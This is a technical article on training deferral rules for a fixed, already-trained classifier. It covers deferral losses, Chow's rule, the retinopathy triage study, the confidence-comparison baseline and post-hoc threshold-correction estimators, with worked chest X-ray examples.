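# Two-stage and post-hoc training of deferral rules for a fixed classifier

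## The deferral problem with a classifier that is already trained

In learning to defer, a machine learning system answers some cases with a classifier and passes the rest to an expert. The classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. The expert may be a person or a larger model that costs more to run. Most of the early formulations trained the classifier and the deferral rule together. Often, though, the classifier already exists and will not be retrained, so only the rule has to be learned. Methods for this narrower problem are called "two-stage", "staged" or "post-hoc" learning to defer.

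### One X-ray and two possible readers

Suppose a clinic screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The classifier h takes an image x and returns a label h(x), disease or no disease. The expert is a radiologist, who would answer m if asked. The true label is y, which the clinic learns later from follow-up tests. The rejector r takes x and returns a number. If r(x) is above 0, the system defers to the radiologist, and otherwise it uses the classifier's label. (Some papers use the opposite sign.) Asking the radiologist has a fixed deferral cost c0, which the clinic pays whether or not the radiologist is right.

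*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes one such system, CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and Google Research built as an add-on to diagnostic models that stay unchanged. CoDoC learns from past cases how the relative accuracy of the model and the clinician changes with the model's confidence score. For each case it uses that score, which lies between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis, but not the image. A few hundred cases are typically enough. In the paper's illustration, the resulting rule accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician in between. On a large UK mammography dataset, one such rule cut false positives by 25% compared with common clinical workflows, without missing any true positives. All the data were historical, so the test did not capture how clinicians would react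 to the system.

### The deferral loss and the best rule for a fixed classifier

To say what a good rejector is, one needs a single number that combines mistakes with the price of asking. Write 1{A} for 1 when A is true and 0 when it is false. The deferral loss on one case is then

- 1{h(x) ≠ y} if r(x) ≤ 0, when the classifier's label stands;
- 1{m ≠ y} + c0 if r(x) > 0, when the expert decides.

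The expected deferral loss, L(h, r), is the average loss over the population of cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a more general version, in which any loss can be assigned to the classifier's and the expert's decisions. This matters in medicine, where a missed infection is usually worse than a false alarm. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues) most closely studies the version above, with the expert's error plus a constant fee, c0. Since a mistake adds 1 to the loss, c0 is measured in mistakes. Setting c0 = 0.05 treats the fees for twenty readings by the radiologist as equal to one wrong diagnosis.

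Now hold h fixed. Let e_h(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong on a case with features x, and e_m(x) the probability that the expert is wrong on it. Keeping the case has expected loss e_h(x). Deferring it has expected loss e_m(x) + c0. If the rejector is free to choose separately at every x, and the choice at one x has no effect on the loss at another, then the way to minimise the average is to take the cheaper option each time:

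defer when e_h(x) > e_m(x) + c0.

The best rejector is r*(x) = e_h(x) − e_m(x) − c0, or any other function with the same sign everywhere. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state the same rule for a general loss, deferring when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the fee. Whether the rule defers at an exact tie doesn't matter, because both options then have the same expected loss once the fee is included. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) makes the same point for the simpler case of a system that can only abstain.

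Later sections reuse the following example. On one X-ray, the model is wrong with probability 0.30 and the radiologist with probability 0.10. With c0 = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.30 if the system keeps the case and 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 if it defers, so it should defer. With c0 = 0.25, the expected loss from deferring rises to 0.35, so the system should keep the case even though the radiologist is still a third as likely to err. The break-even value of c0 is 0.20, the gap between the two error rates. A wrong decision increases the expected loss by the absolute value of r*(x), which is 0.15 for keeping this X-ray when c0 = 0.05 and 0.05 for deferring it when c0 = 0.25. Mistakes on cases near the boundary, which are hard to get right, therefore add little to the expected loss.

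The derivation assumed that cases do not interact, but when a radiologist has a backlog, each deferral makes later patients wait. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best policy for a fixed large language model (LLM) backed by a queue of human reviewers. The comparison has the same form, but the marginal cost of deferral replaces the fee. This is the immediate cost of the review plus the expected rise in future costs from a longer queue. The threshold therefore depends on the backlog, and an image worth deferring when the queue is short may not be worth deferring when forty others are waiting.

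The quantity e_h(x) is the error of the classifier that the clinic actually has, which may not be the best possible one. In Mozannar and Sontag's optimum, where the classifier is also free to vary, h picks the most probable label at each x, and the system defers when that label's probability is no greater than the expert's chance of being right. A frozen classifier may pick a less probable label, which the rejector can avoid by deferring but cannot correct. Suppose the frozen model gave the other answer on the X-ray above, and so was wrong with probability 0.70. The rule would then defer even at c0 = 0.25, since 0.70 is more than 0.35, although a better classifier would have kept the case at an expected loss of 0.30.

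The same argument applies with several experts, and the rejector becomes a router. In *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning*, Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024) give each expert its own querying fee and show that the best router assigns each case to the model or expert with the lowest expected cost.

### Chow's rule as the constant-cost case

Letting a classifier decline a case is a much older idea than learning to defer. The older setting does not model what happens after the classifier declines, and instead applies a fixed penalty c for declining. Replacing e_m(x) + c0 with c gives a rule that declines when e_h(x) > c. For a classifier that always picks the most probable label, this is Chow's rule, published in 1970, which answers only when that label's probability is above 1 − c.

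*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with c = 0.2. The classifier should answer when its top label has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The paper follows most of the literature in taking c below 0.5, so that declining is always better than giving an answer with less than an even chance of being right. With only two labels, a c above 0.5 would make declining pointless, because the more probable label is wrong at most half the time.

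Chow's rule is also exactly right for deferral if the expert is equally reliable on every case. If a radiologist errs on 10% of X-rays whatever they look like and charges a fee of 0.05, deferring always has an expected loss of 0.15, so the system should keep the model's prediction when it has a probability above 0.85 of being correct. The rule can fail when the expert's reliability varies. Suppose the model's error on a second X-ray is again 0.30 but the radiologist's is 0.40, perhaps because the sign of disease is too faint for the eye. A rule that assumes a loss of 0.15 still defers, but the expected loss from deferring is now 0.45, which is 0.15 more than from keeping the model's prediction. No threshold on the model's confidence can separate the two X-rays, because the model is equally confident on both.

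Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued more generally that deciding which cases to automate requires estimates of both algorithmic and human error for each case. In their main application, detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, they treated the neural network as fixed. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the cases and far more than its average on a small set of others, a difference that can't be inferred from its overall accuracy.

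### Neither error rate is known

Everything so far took e_h(x) and e_m(x) as given. In practice nobody knows either of them for a new case.

Designers usually have a set of past cases, each with the features x, the true label y and the expert's answer m. They can run the frozen classifier on these cases to see whether it was right. On a single past X-ray, the classifier's error minus the expert's error is 1, 0 or −1, but the rule needs the expected value of that difference, which is 0.20 in the example. Since the same image hardly ever occurs twice, a method has to estimate it by pooling cases that it treats as similar, and the quality of the rule depends on how well it does so.

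A new case is harder because the expert's answer is also missing. The system has x, the classifier's label and usually some confidence scores. It cannot look at m before deciding, since obtaining m incurs the cost c0. Mozannar and Sontag add that the expert may have information the system lacks, such as a patient's history that privacy rules keep out of the model's inputs. Then e_m(x) is an average over the possible histories, and the rejector must predict how useful the hidden information will be.

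The methods differ in what they estimate. Some estimate both error rates and compare them. Others estimate only one and assume the other. Saketos and colleagues, for example, assume their human reviewers are always right, so they only have to learn the LLM's accuracy. A third group estimates the difference between the two rates directly, or only its sign. Narasimhan and colleagues offer one method of the first type and one of the third, and suggest that predicting whether the expert is worth asking may be easier than predicting the expert's error rate. That seems plausible, since the decision depends only on which side of the boundary a case falls.

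### Two-stage and joint training

Joint, or single-stage, training uses one objective to train the classifier and the rejector together, while two-stage training trains the classifier first. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, by Mao, Mohri and colleagues, describes the usual sequence. The classifier is trained with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the true label, and the rejector is then trained with a second loss that depends on that classifier. The rejector therefore adapts to the mistakes of a classifier that was trained without regard to the rejector or the expert.

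Two-stage training requires the classifier to stay frozen while the rejector learns, so having two steps in the training code is not enough. Mao and colleagues mention a scheme by Okati and colleagues that alternates between the two components, retraining the classifier in each round on the cases where it does better than the human. Each round has two steps, but the scheme belongs with joint training because the classifier keeps changing in response to the expert.

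Retraining often takes too much time and computing power. Mao and colleagues estimate that retraining an LLM could take several weeks or months, and Montreuil and colleagues point out that most users lack the computing power to do it. In other cases the model is closed. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool may get only a score for each image, so CoDoC's designers required that it work without access to a model's inner workings or training data. Sometimes a clinic has used and validated a classifier for years before anyone proposes a deferral system, and changing the model would mean validating it again.

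When a classifier is frozen, designers can still choose what information the rejector uses. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can abstain, distinguishes three designs. A separated rejector looks only at the input and filters cases before they reach the classifier. It is simple and works with any model, but it often performs worse because it cannot use the classifier's pattern of mistakes. A dependent rejector also uses the classifier's output, typically a confidence score, and is only as good as that score. Designers can add either of these to an existing model. The third design integrates classification and rejection in one model, so that each can influence the other during training, but it requires detailed knowledge of the classifier and sometimes a new learning algorithm. Losing that mutual influence can reduce accuracy,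 because a frozen classifier cannot concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak.

### Surrogate losses and calibration

Directly minimising the deferral loss is a poor way to train a rejector. As a function of r(x), the loss is flat except for a jump at 0, where the decision flips, so small changes to the rejector's parameters usually leave the loss unchanged and gradient-based training cannot tell which way to move. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that exact minimisation is computationally intractable for most classes of model. The standard remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the jump. A common choice is φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), which is large when z is very negative and close to 0 when z is large. For a frozen h, Narasimhan and colleagues use a surrogate of the form 1{h(x) ≠ y} · φ(r(x)) + (1{m ≠ y} + c0) · φ(−r(x)). The first term pushes r(x)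 up when the classifier is wrong, and the second pushes it down in proportion to the cost of asking. On the example X-ray with c0 = 0.05, the expected surrogate is 0.30 · φ(r) + 0.15 · φ(−r), which is minimised at r = log(0.30/0.15), about 0.69. This is positive, so the system defers. With c0 = 0.25, the minimum is at log(0.30/0.35), about −0.15, so the system keeps the case. The surrogate and the deferral loss take different values, but the surrogate's minimum falls on the correct side of 0, a property that consistency guarantees make precise.

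Calibration matters for any method that plugs estimated probabilities into the optimal rule. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the labels it gives with confidence 0.70 are right. Suppose the model reports 0.90 on the example X-ray, where its true chance of being right is 0.70. Its apparent error is 0.10, below the expected loss of 0.15 from deferring at c0 = 0.05, so the system wrongly keeps the case. A report of 0.80 would also have been too high, but the system would have correctly deferred the case. Charoenphakdee and colleagues warn that such probabilities can be hard to estimate with deep networks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had already shown that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.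 For LLMs, Saketos and colleagues use the agreement among several generated answers as a confidence signal. Since even unanimous answers can be wrong, they learn from expert feedback how often the LLM is right at each level of agreement. Deferral also needs calibrated estimates of the expert's accuracy, so *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* studies how well deferral systems estimate the probability that a given expert will label a given case correctly. Even perfect calibration is not enough. A model that is right on 85% of all X-rays and reports 0.85 for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which ones to defer.

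## Direct triage: comparing the model's predicted error with the human's

The obvious way to build a rejector for a frozen classifier is to estimate the human's error e_h(x) and the model's error e_m(x) separately and subtract one from the other. Raghu and colleagues did this in 2019 for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease. Their accuracy figures come from an image classifier of that period and are now out of date, but researchers still compare new deferral systems with a simplified version of the method.

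### A budget of doctors' time in place of a fee

The deferral loss charges c0 each time the system asks the expert. Raghu and colleagues instead imagined a planner with a fixed amount of human effort, B, to spread over all the cases. A unit of effort could be a minute of a doctor's time or, as in their experiment, one doctor's opinion. Write e_m(x, k) for the probability that the human decision on case x is wrong after k units of effort. The planner chooses a set S of cases to automate, leaves the remaining cases, T, to the doctors, and gives each case in T some effort k_x. The aim is to

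- minimise the sum of e_h(x) over S plus the sum of e_m(x, k_x) over T,
- while keeping the sum of k_x over T at or below B.

If S contains every case, this is full automation. If S is empty, the doctors handle every case, but the planner must still decide which images get a second opinion, since a second opinion helps more on some images than on others.

A budget has much the same effect as a fee, because effort spent on one image is not available for another. Let p be the number of errors that one unit of effort could have prevented elsewhere. Deferring a case for k units of effort is then worthwhile when e_h(x) > e_m(x, k) + pk, which is the earlier rule with c0 = pk. The size of the budget and how much the doctors' effort helps determine p, so nobody has to choose it.

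An exact solution would require e_m(x, k) for every case at every level of effort. Raghu and colleagues simplified the problem by giving every deferred case the same effort. Suppose there are N cases and the doctors can supply bN opinions. If the planner automates a share α of the cases, each remaining case gets b/(1 − α) opinions. With 1,000 images, 1,000 opinions and half the images automated, each of the other 500 gets two. Compared with full automation, deferring a case lowers the expected number of errors by

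t(x) = e_h(x) − e_m(x, b/(1 − α)).

This is the triage score. For a given α, the best choice is to rank the cases by t(x) and send the highest (1 − α)N to the doctors. The planner then tries different values of α and keeps the one with the lowest total error. (Raghu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so in their paper the highest scores go to the algorithm.)

### One diagnostic network and two error predictors

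Doctors grade photographs of the retina from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most severe form). A grade of 3 or more makes the case "referable", meaning the patient needs to see a specialist promptly. Raghu and colleagues trained Inception-v3, an image-recognition network pretrained on ordinary photographs, to predict the five grades. Most training images had grades from one to three doctors. Where the doctors differed, the network learned from the distribution of their grades, so an image with grades 2, 3 and 3 counted as one third grade 2 and two thirds grade 3.

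The score s(x) is the sum of the network's outputs for grades 3, 4 and 5, and it lies between 0 and 1. The system classifies a case as referable when s(x) reaches a cutoff. Raghu and colleagues set the cutoff so that the network referred as many patients as would be referred based on the doctors' pooled grades, which kept specialists' workload the same.

They then kept this network fixed and trained two small networks that take its embedding, rather than the photograph, as input. The embedding is a list of numbers that the large network computes just before its output layer.

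One small network predicts whether the diagnostic network is wrong. It is trained on whether the diagnostic network's call on each image matched the doctors' pooled grade. The other small network predicts whether doctors are wrong. Its labels were harder to define because the training images had no independent truth to check the doctors against. Raghu and colleagues therefore used only images with at least two grades, split each image's grades into two equal groups, and turned each group into a single referable-or-not decision. If the two decisions differed, they labeled the image 1, for high doctor error, and 0 otherwise. The triage score is the diagnostic network's predicted error minus the doctors' predicted error.

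The framework's optimisation problem requires e_m(x, k), but the doctor-error network outputs one number per image regardless of k, so the ranking is the same for every α. Suppose the model errs on an image with probability 0.05 and a single doctor errs with probability 0.10. Deferring to one doctor makes the decision worse, but if three doctors vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 0.028, and the image is worth deferring. A score that does not depend on k ranks the image the same in both cases.

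### What the retinopathy study found

Each test image had many individual grades and one adjudicated grade, which served as the truth. To produce such a grade, as Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) describe in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, three retina specialists grade each image independently, then discuss every image on which they differ until they reach a consensus. No doctor took part in the triage experiment. Raghu and colleagues instead simulated the doctors' decisions by drawing from the recorded grades and taking a majority vote, with budgets of one, two or three grades per image on average. When the grades did not divide evenly, the spare ones went to the images that the triage score ranked as hardest.

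Doctors alone were wrong on about 5.5% of images and the network alone on about 4%. With triage, the error fell to about 3.5%. Raghu and colleagues credit this figure to "optimal triage" without saying which triage score they mean or how large the doctors' budget was. They tested both the difference between the two predicted error rates, which a clinic could compute for a new patient, and the difference between the true error rates, which it could not. Triage with either score beat full automation and doctors alone at some intermediate share of automated cases, but the true error rates gave much better results. The error with the predicted rates may therefore have been higher than 3.5%.

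The improvement is also small in absolute terms. Krause and colleagues adjudicated sets of 1,958 and 3,737 images. Raghu and colleagues do not say which images they used, but half a percentage point is only about 10 images in the first set or 19 in the second. But they found the same pattern when they changed the voting threshold, when they counted the network's grade alongside the doctors', and on another dataset with noisier labels.

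The case for triage depends on how unevenly errors are distributed across images. For each test image, Raghu and colleagues defined the doctors' error rate as the share of individual doctors who misjudged whether it was referable. The network gives only one answer per image, so they had to construct its error rate. They drew one doctor's grade for each image, counted the referable grades, and had the network refer the same number of images, choosing those with its highest scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and recorded how often the network was wrong on each image. (The definition in their main text is reversed, but the appendix gives the algorithm correctly.) The network had the lower error rate more often than the doctors did, but the doctors did better on about 5% of images, and on about 10% in the noisier dataset.

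The size of the error-free block at the other end depended on how Raghu and colleagues ranked the images. They first ranked them by the network's own uncertainty, s(x)(1 − s(x)), which is largest when the score is 0.5 and requires no extra computation. The 35% of images with the least uncertainty contained no errors. Ranking by the two error predictors raised this to 44%. Both figures are averages over three training runs.

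Such blocks matter if a machine's mistake is worse than the same mistake by a doctor. Suppose it counts λ times as much, so the planner minimises λ times the algorithm's errors plus the doctors' errors. Even if λ is very large, the planner has no reason to give back to the doctors cases on which the algorithm is never wrong.

"Never" is too strong for a deployed system. The 44% comes from going down the ranking until the first error appears, which requires the true labels, and a clinic has to fix its cutoff before it knows them. If the test set was the smaller of Krause and colleagues' two, 44% of it is about 860 images. Even with a cutoff fixed beforehand, zero errors in 860 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 0.35%. The measure is also fragile. On the noisier dataset, where plain uncertainty did better, one of the three runs placed two errors early in the ranking, which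 cut the error-free share for the two predictors from 24% to 10%.

### Choosing cases and adding doctors

Triage can lower the error by sending each image to the model or a doctor, whichever is more accurate on it, and by using the time that automation saves to have more doctors read each remaining image. Raghu and colleagues describe both effects but give no separate figure for either.

The triage score splits neatly into the two parts. If a deferred image gets k opinions, then

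e_h(x) − e_m(x, k) = [e_h(x) − e_m(x, 1)] + [e_m(x, 1) − e_m(x, k)].

The expression in the first bracket is the gain from giving the image to one doctor instead of the network, and the rest is the gain from the extra doctors. With one doctor per deferred image, deferral reduces errors only on the 5% or so of images where doctors beat the network. To produce the whole half-point improvement over full automation, the doctors' average error rate on those images would have to be 10 percentage points lower than the network's. That isn't implausible, so selection alone could explain the result, but so could selection combined with the extra doctors. A run with a single grade for each deferred image would have shown how much selection contributed.

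Separate evidence suggests that extra readers help with this disease. In Krause and colleagues' data, individual retina specialists caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that were moderate or worse, while a majority vote of the same three caught 88.1%. The other 11.9% were found only when the specialists discussed the images. Since these specialists also set the reference standard, the figures may overstate their accuracy. Voting helps when each doctor is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of three doctors independently misreads an image with probability 0.6, voting raises the probability of a misreading slightly, to 0.648.

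The comparison with full automation also leaves out the cost of the doctors. Triage uses as many grades as the doctors-only baseline, so that comparison is fair, but full automation uses none. Even at the smallest budget, one grade per image, reducing the error rate from 4% to 3.5% takes 200 grades for each error avoided. With the clinic's fee of c0 = 0.05 from the earlier example, the expected loss would be 0.04 for full automation and 0.035 + 0.05 = 0.085 for triage. The result supports triage for a health service that already employs the doctors and wants to use their time better, but not for one that pays for each reading, unless triage deferred far fewer images.

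### Where the error estimates fall short

Raghu and colleagues knew that the network's scores were poorly calibrated, so they retrained its top layer on images with several grades. They also used the 2,000-draw simulation because they did not trust s(x) as a probability. Poor calibration does not harm the diagnosis, which depends only on how the images rank. But triage subtracts one error estimate from another, so both must be on the same scale. If the estimates of doctor error are all twice as large as they should be, the triage ranking changes even if they order the images perfectly by difficulty for doctors.

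There is reason to expect a mismatch of about that size, because the training label for doctor error is disagreement between doctors. Suppose each doctor independently gets an image wrong with probability e. Two doctors then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). At e = 0.10 this is 0.18, nearly double the error rate. It is also 0.18 at e = 0.90, so an image that nine in ten doctors misread appears as easy as one that nine in ten read correctly.

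Shared mistakes of this kind occur in retinopathy. Krause and colleagues looked at 193 images on which the majority of three ophthalmologists differed from the adjudicated grade. The most common cause, in 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as specks of dust on the lens that look like disease. The same speck can appear in many photographs, so it can mislead several doctors in the same way.

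Still, disagreement among doctors carries a good deal of information about error. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to predict disagreement and tested them against adjudicated grades. Given one image that the doctors' median grade put on the wrong side of the referral threshold and one it put on the right side, their best model scored the misjudged image higher 86.2% of the time. It also ranked images by how far individual doctors strayed from the adjudicated grade about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades.

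That earlier work also explains why a separate network predicts disagreement, even though disagreement could be computed from the diagnostic network's output. Imagine two patients with identical photographs but different medical histories, which only the doctors see. The histories make it plain that one patient is ill and the other is not, so doctors agree completely about each. A classifier with only the photographs can do no better than give each patient a 50% chance of illness, and a calculation from that output would suggest that doctors disagree half the time. The 2018 paper proves that this two-step calculation overestimates disagreement whenever the image lacks relevant information, while predicting disagreement directly gives the right answer on average.

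The estimate of the network's own error has two problems that get less attention. First, its training labels are based on the doctors' pooled grade, so an image counts as a network error if the network was right and the doctors were wrong. The predictor then learns to send similar images to the doctors, who are likely to misread them again. Second, the predictor trains on the same images as the diagnostic network. Networks usually make fewer mistakes on those images than on new ones, so the predictor has fewer errors to learn from, and those errors may not be typical.

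Raghu and colleagues suggested, based on the large gap between triage by predicted errors and triage by true errors, that better triage predictors might improve care more than further small gains in diagnostic accuracy. But better predictors can't close all of that gap. The true-error benchmark uses each test image's adjudicated grade and doctors' actual performance on that image, while even the best possible rejector has only the input x. Better predictors would help, but the benchmark doesn't show by how much.

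### The confidence-comparison baseline

Later researchers kept the idea of comparing two estimates and dropped most of the rest. Mozannar and Sontag describe the simplified version and credit it to Raghu and colleagues. Train a classifier in the ordinary way and take its highest label probability, max p(x), as its chance of being right. Train another model to predict q(x), the probability that the expert is right. Then defer when the expert looks more reliable. With a fee, the rejector is

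r(x) = q(x) − c0 − max p(x).

This version has no budget and does not reallocate the doctors' time. It also has no separate network for the classifier's errors, so it relies fully on the classifier's own probabilities. It improves on the original in one respect, because the label for q(x) is whether the expert's answer matched the truth, so a mistake that every doctor makes still counts as a mistake. The designers therefore need true labels that do not come from the expert. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of chest X-rays where three or more radiologists agree on the label and the expert is a different radiologist.

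The rule is the best one for that classifier if both probabilities are exact. Otherwise, the extra loss is at most the sum of the average absolute errors in the two estimates. Both models therefore need to be calibrated, as *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) argues for deferral systems in general.

Ignoring the fee, deferral can reduce errors only if the expert knows something that is not in x or the classifier falls short of an ideal one, which knows the exact probability of each label given x. Both are common in practice, and a frozen classifier is especially likely to fall short because it can't be retrained. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) examines whether q(x) can exceed max p(x) when the classifier is ideal. The paper writes q(x), the human's chance of being right, as an average of the label probabilities, weighted by how often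 the human gives each label. If disease has probability 0.7 and the radiologist reports disease on 70% of such images, the radiologist is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. An average can't exceed its largest term, so under this formula the human never beats the ideal classifier. The formula assumes that the human's answer is independent of the true label given x, which rules out experts who have relevant information that is not in x.

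In Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, the confidence-comparison baseline did well when the expert's strengths were easy to learn. They used about 25,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Their simulated expert was less accurate on tweets that a language model had identified as African-American English. The baseline reached 92.4% accuracy, against 93.2% for a rule that knew the expert's exact error rates and 89.5% for the classifier alone. So estimating the expert's reliability, rather than knowing it, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

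On a set of small photographs labelled by crowdworkers, the combined system was about as accurate as a simulated average crowdworker (95.1% versus 95.2%), but it sent only about a fifth of the images to the crowdworker.

In the tweet experiment, Mozannar and Sontag also measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged African-American English tweets than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for an expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the two were combined by comparing their confidence, the gap was 0.449, about twice the classifier's gap. A rule that compares only the chances of being right does not account for how the remaining mistakes are distributed between groups.

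The baseline is still in use. Mozannar and colleagues included it, under the name CompareConfidence, in a benchmark with several sets of real human labels. They note that its classifier cannot adapt to the human, which is their main argument for joint training. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) includes it among seven baselines, along with selective prediction, which defers whenever the classifier is unsure, regardless of how good the human is.

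Soen and colleagues tested a variant in 2026 for the case where the expert is a larger model. It predicts the expert's highest label probability and defers when that exceeds the classifier's. The rejector can be trained without true labels, but the method assumes the expert's confidence is accurate, so an overconfident expert will receive cases that the classifier would have handled better. Another of their baselines follows the logic of the triage score and directly predicts the difference between the two models' accuracy on each case.

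## Post-hoc estimators: correcting the threshold or training only the rejector

In 2022 Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two alternatives to the confidence-comparison baseline. Threshold correction uses a single network to estimate the reliability of the classifier and the expert, then applies the optimal rule for whatever fee the user sets. Rejector training skips the estimates and fits the rejector r directly to the mistakes of a frozen classifier. Both methods address a problem with the joint losses of the time, which performed badly unless asking the expert was free.

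### Why a fee weakened the joint losses

The joint loss of Mozannar and Sontag treats deferral as one more class. A network for L labels gets L + 1 outputs, and a softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. Write p_k(x) for the probability on label k and p_D(x) for the probability on "defer". With a fee of c0, Narasimhan and colleagues write the loss on one case as

−log p_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log p_D(x) − c0 · Σ_k log p_k(x),

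where the sum runs over all L labels. The first term rewards the true label and the second rewards deferral when the expert is right. The third appears only when c0 is above 0, and it rewards every label, including the wrong ones. The fee should make keeping a case more attractive, and this loss achieves that by adding c0 to the weight of each label. The effect is the same as label smoothing, a technique that trains a classifier towards a mixture of the true label and all the others.

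If the expert is always wrong on a case x, the best value of p_k(x) is (P(k | x) + c0) / (1 + L · c0), so the gap between the most probable label and the runner-up shrinks by a factor of 1 + L · c0. With c0 = 0.05, this factor is 1.1 for two labels, 6 for 100 labels and 51 for 1,000. The most probable label still comes first, so the loss remains consistent. But a network trained on finite data can easily swap two labels whose target probabilities are almost equal.

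Narasimhan and colleagues showed the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an eight-layer network as the classifier and a 32-layer one as the expert. As c0 rose, the classifier underfit, losing accuracy even on its own training images. The loss of accuracy was smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A second joint loss, one-versus-all, trains a separate yes-or-no output for each label and for deferral. It also led to underfitting once they extended it to include a fee. Mozannar and Sontag's original version causes somewhat less underfitting because it smooths the labels only on cases that the expert gets wrong.

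The smoothing term vanishes at c0 = 0, so both post-hoc methods leave c0 out when they train the classifier and introduce it afterwards. A factor of 1.1 gives a clinic that sorts X-rays into two classes little reason to change methods. The better reason is that the clinic may want to change c0 or may be unable to retrain the classifier.

### Correcting the threshold

Let π_k(x) be an estimate of the probability of label k, and ε(x) an estimate of the expert's error e_m(x). The classifier picks the label with the largest π_k(x), and the system should

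defer when 1 − max π_k(x) > ε(x) + c0.

Suppose both estimates are exact on the example X-ray, so the network outputs 0.70 for its top label and 0.10 for the radiologist's error. The system then decides as before, deferring at c0 = 0.05 and keeping the case at c0 = 0.25. Both decisions use the same two outputs, so the clinic can change the fee c0 without any training.

Now suppose the outputs are slightly off, at 0.75 and 0.12. The decisions at those two fees stay the same, but the break-even fee drops from 0.20 to 0.13. For any fee between 0.13 and 0.20, the system wrongly keeps the X-ray. At c0 = 0.15, this mistake raises the expected loss by 0.05.

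As a formula, this is just the confidence-comparison rule with ε(x) in place of 1 − q(x). What Narasimhan and colleagues changed is the training. Earlier versions fitted two separate models, while theirs is one network that computes L label scores and one deferral score, s(x), from the same embedding. With c0 = 0, its hybrid loss is

−log π_y(x) + 1{m = y} · φ(s(x)) + 1{m ≠ y} · φ(−s(x)),

where φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) as before. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy over the L labels. The other two amount to a logistic regression on whether the expert is right. Write σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) for the sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability. At a given x, the loss is lowest when σ(s(x)) equals the expert's accuracy. For the radiologist that is 0.90, so s(x) should be log(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. The error estimate is then ε(x) = 1 − σ(s(x)). (The main text leaves out the "1 −", but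 a table of deferral rules in the *Supplementary material for "Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert"* has the correct form.)

The hybrid loss takes the label probabilities from a softmax and the expert's accuracy from a sigmoid, because each of the older losses estimates only one of these well. In the joint softmax with no fee, an expert with accuracy A should get p_D = A/(1 + A), so A can be recovered as p_D/(1 − p_D). An output of 0.474 gives an accuracy of 0.90, but an output of 0.55 gives an impossible 1.22, and nothing in the softmax prevents this. The one-versus-all loss keeps the expert's accuracy between 0 and 1, but its label outputs need not sum to 1, and several can be high at once when there are many labels. On CIFAR-100, the hybrid's label probabilities fitted the data better than those of the one-versus-all loss.

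Threshold correction is therefore only partly post-hoc. The fee is applied after training, but the expert's answers are used during training and shape the embedding from which the label scores are computed. A hospital that has bought a closed diagnostic tool can't train it on the hybrid loss. It can still fit ε(x) separately and apply the same rule, which is the confidence-comparison baseline.

Other methods also estimate first and choose the rule later. Soen and colleagues' (2026) method produces a score that users can threshold at different deferral rates without retraining. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, add side conditions, such as a cap on the deferral rate or a limit on how far the rate of positive decisions may differ between two demographic groups. A cap acts as a penalty on each deferral, as Raghu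 and colleagues' budget did. Under a fairness condition, however, the best label for a case may no longer be the most probable one, so Charusaie and Samadi choose labels and deferrals together. They argue that freezing the classifier's labels first is risky here because a fair classifier and a fair human can combine into an unfair system.

### How estimation errors enter the excess risk

Threshold correction is only as good as π and ε. Theorem 2 of Narasimhan and colleagues puts a limit on the damage. Write η_k(x) for the true probability of label k, and L* for the expected deferral loss of the best possible system, in which the classifier is also free to vary. Then

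L(h, r) − L* ≤ (1 + c0) · E[Σ_k |η_k(x) − π_k(x)|] + 2 · E[|e_m(x) − ε(x)|],

where E is the average over cases. The left side is the excess risk.

The proof starts from the fact that the rule always takes the option with the lowest estimated loss. The rule can choose a worse option only if it underestimates that option's loss or overestimates the loss of a better one, and the size of these errors bounds the excess loss. Errors in π can make the classifier choose the wrong label and can distort the comparison with the expert, while errors in ε affect only the comparison.

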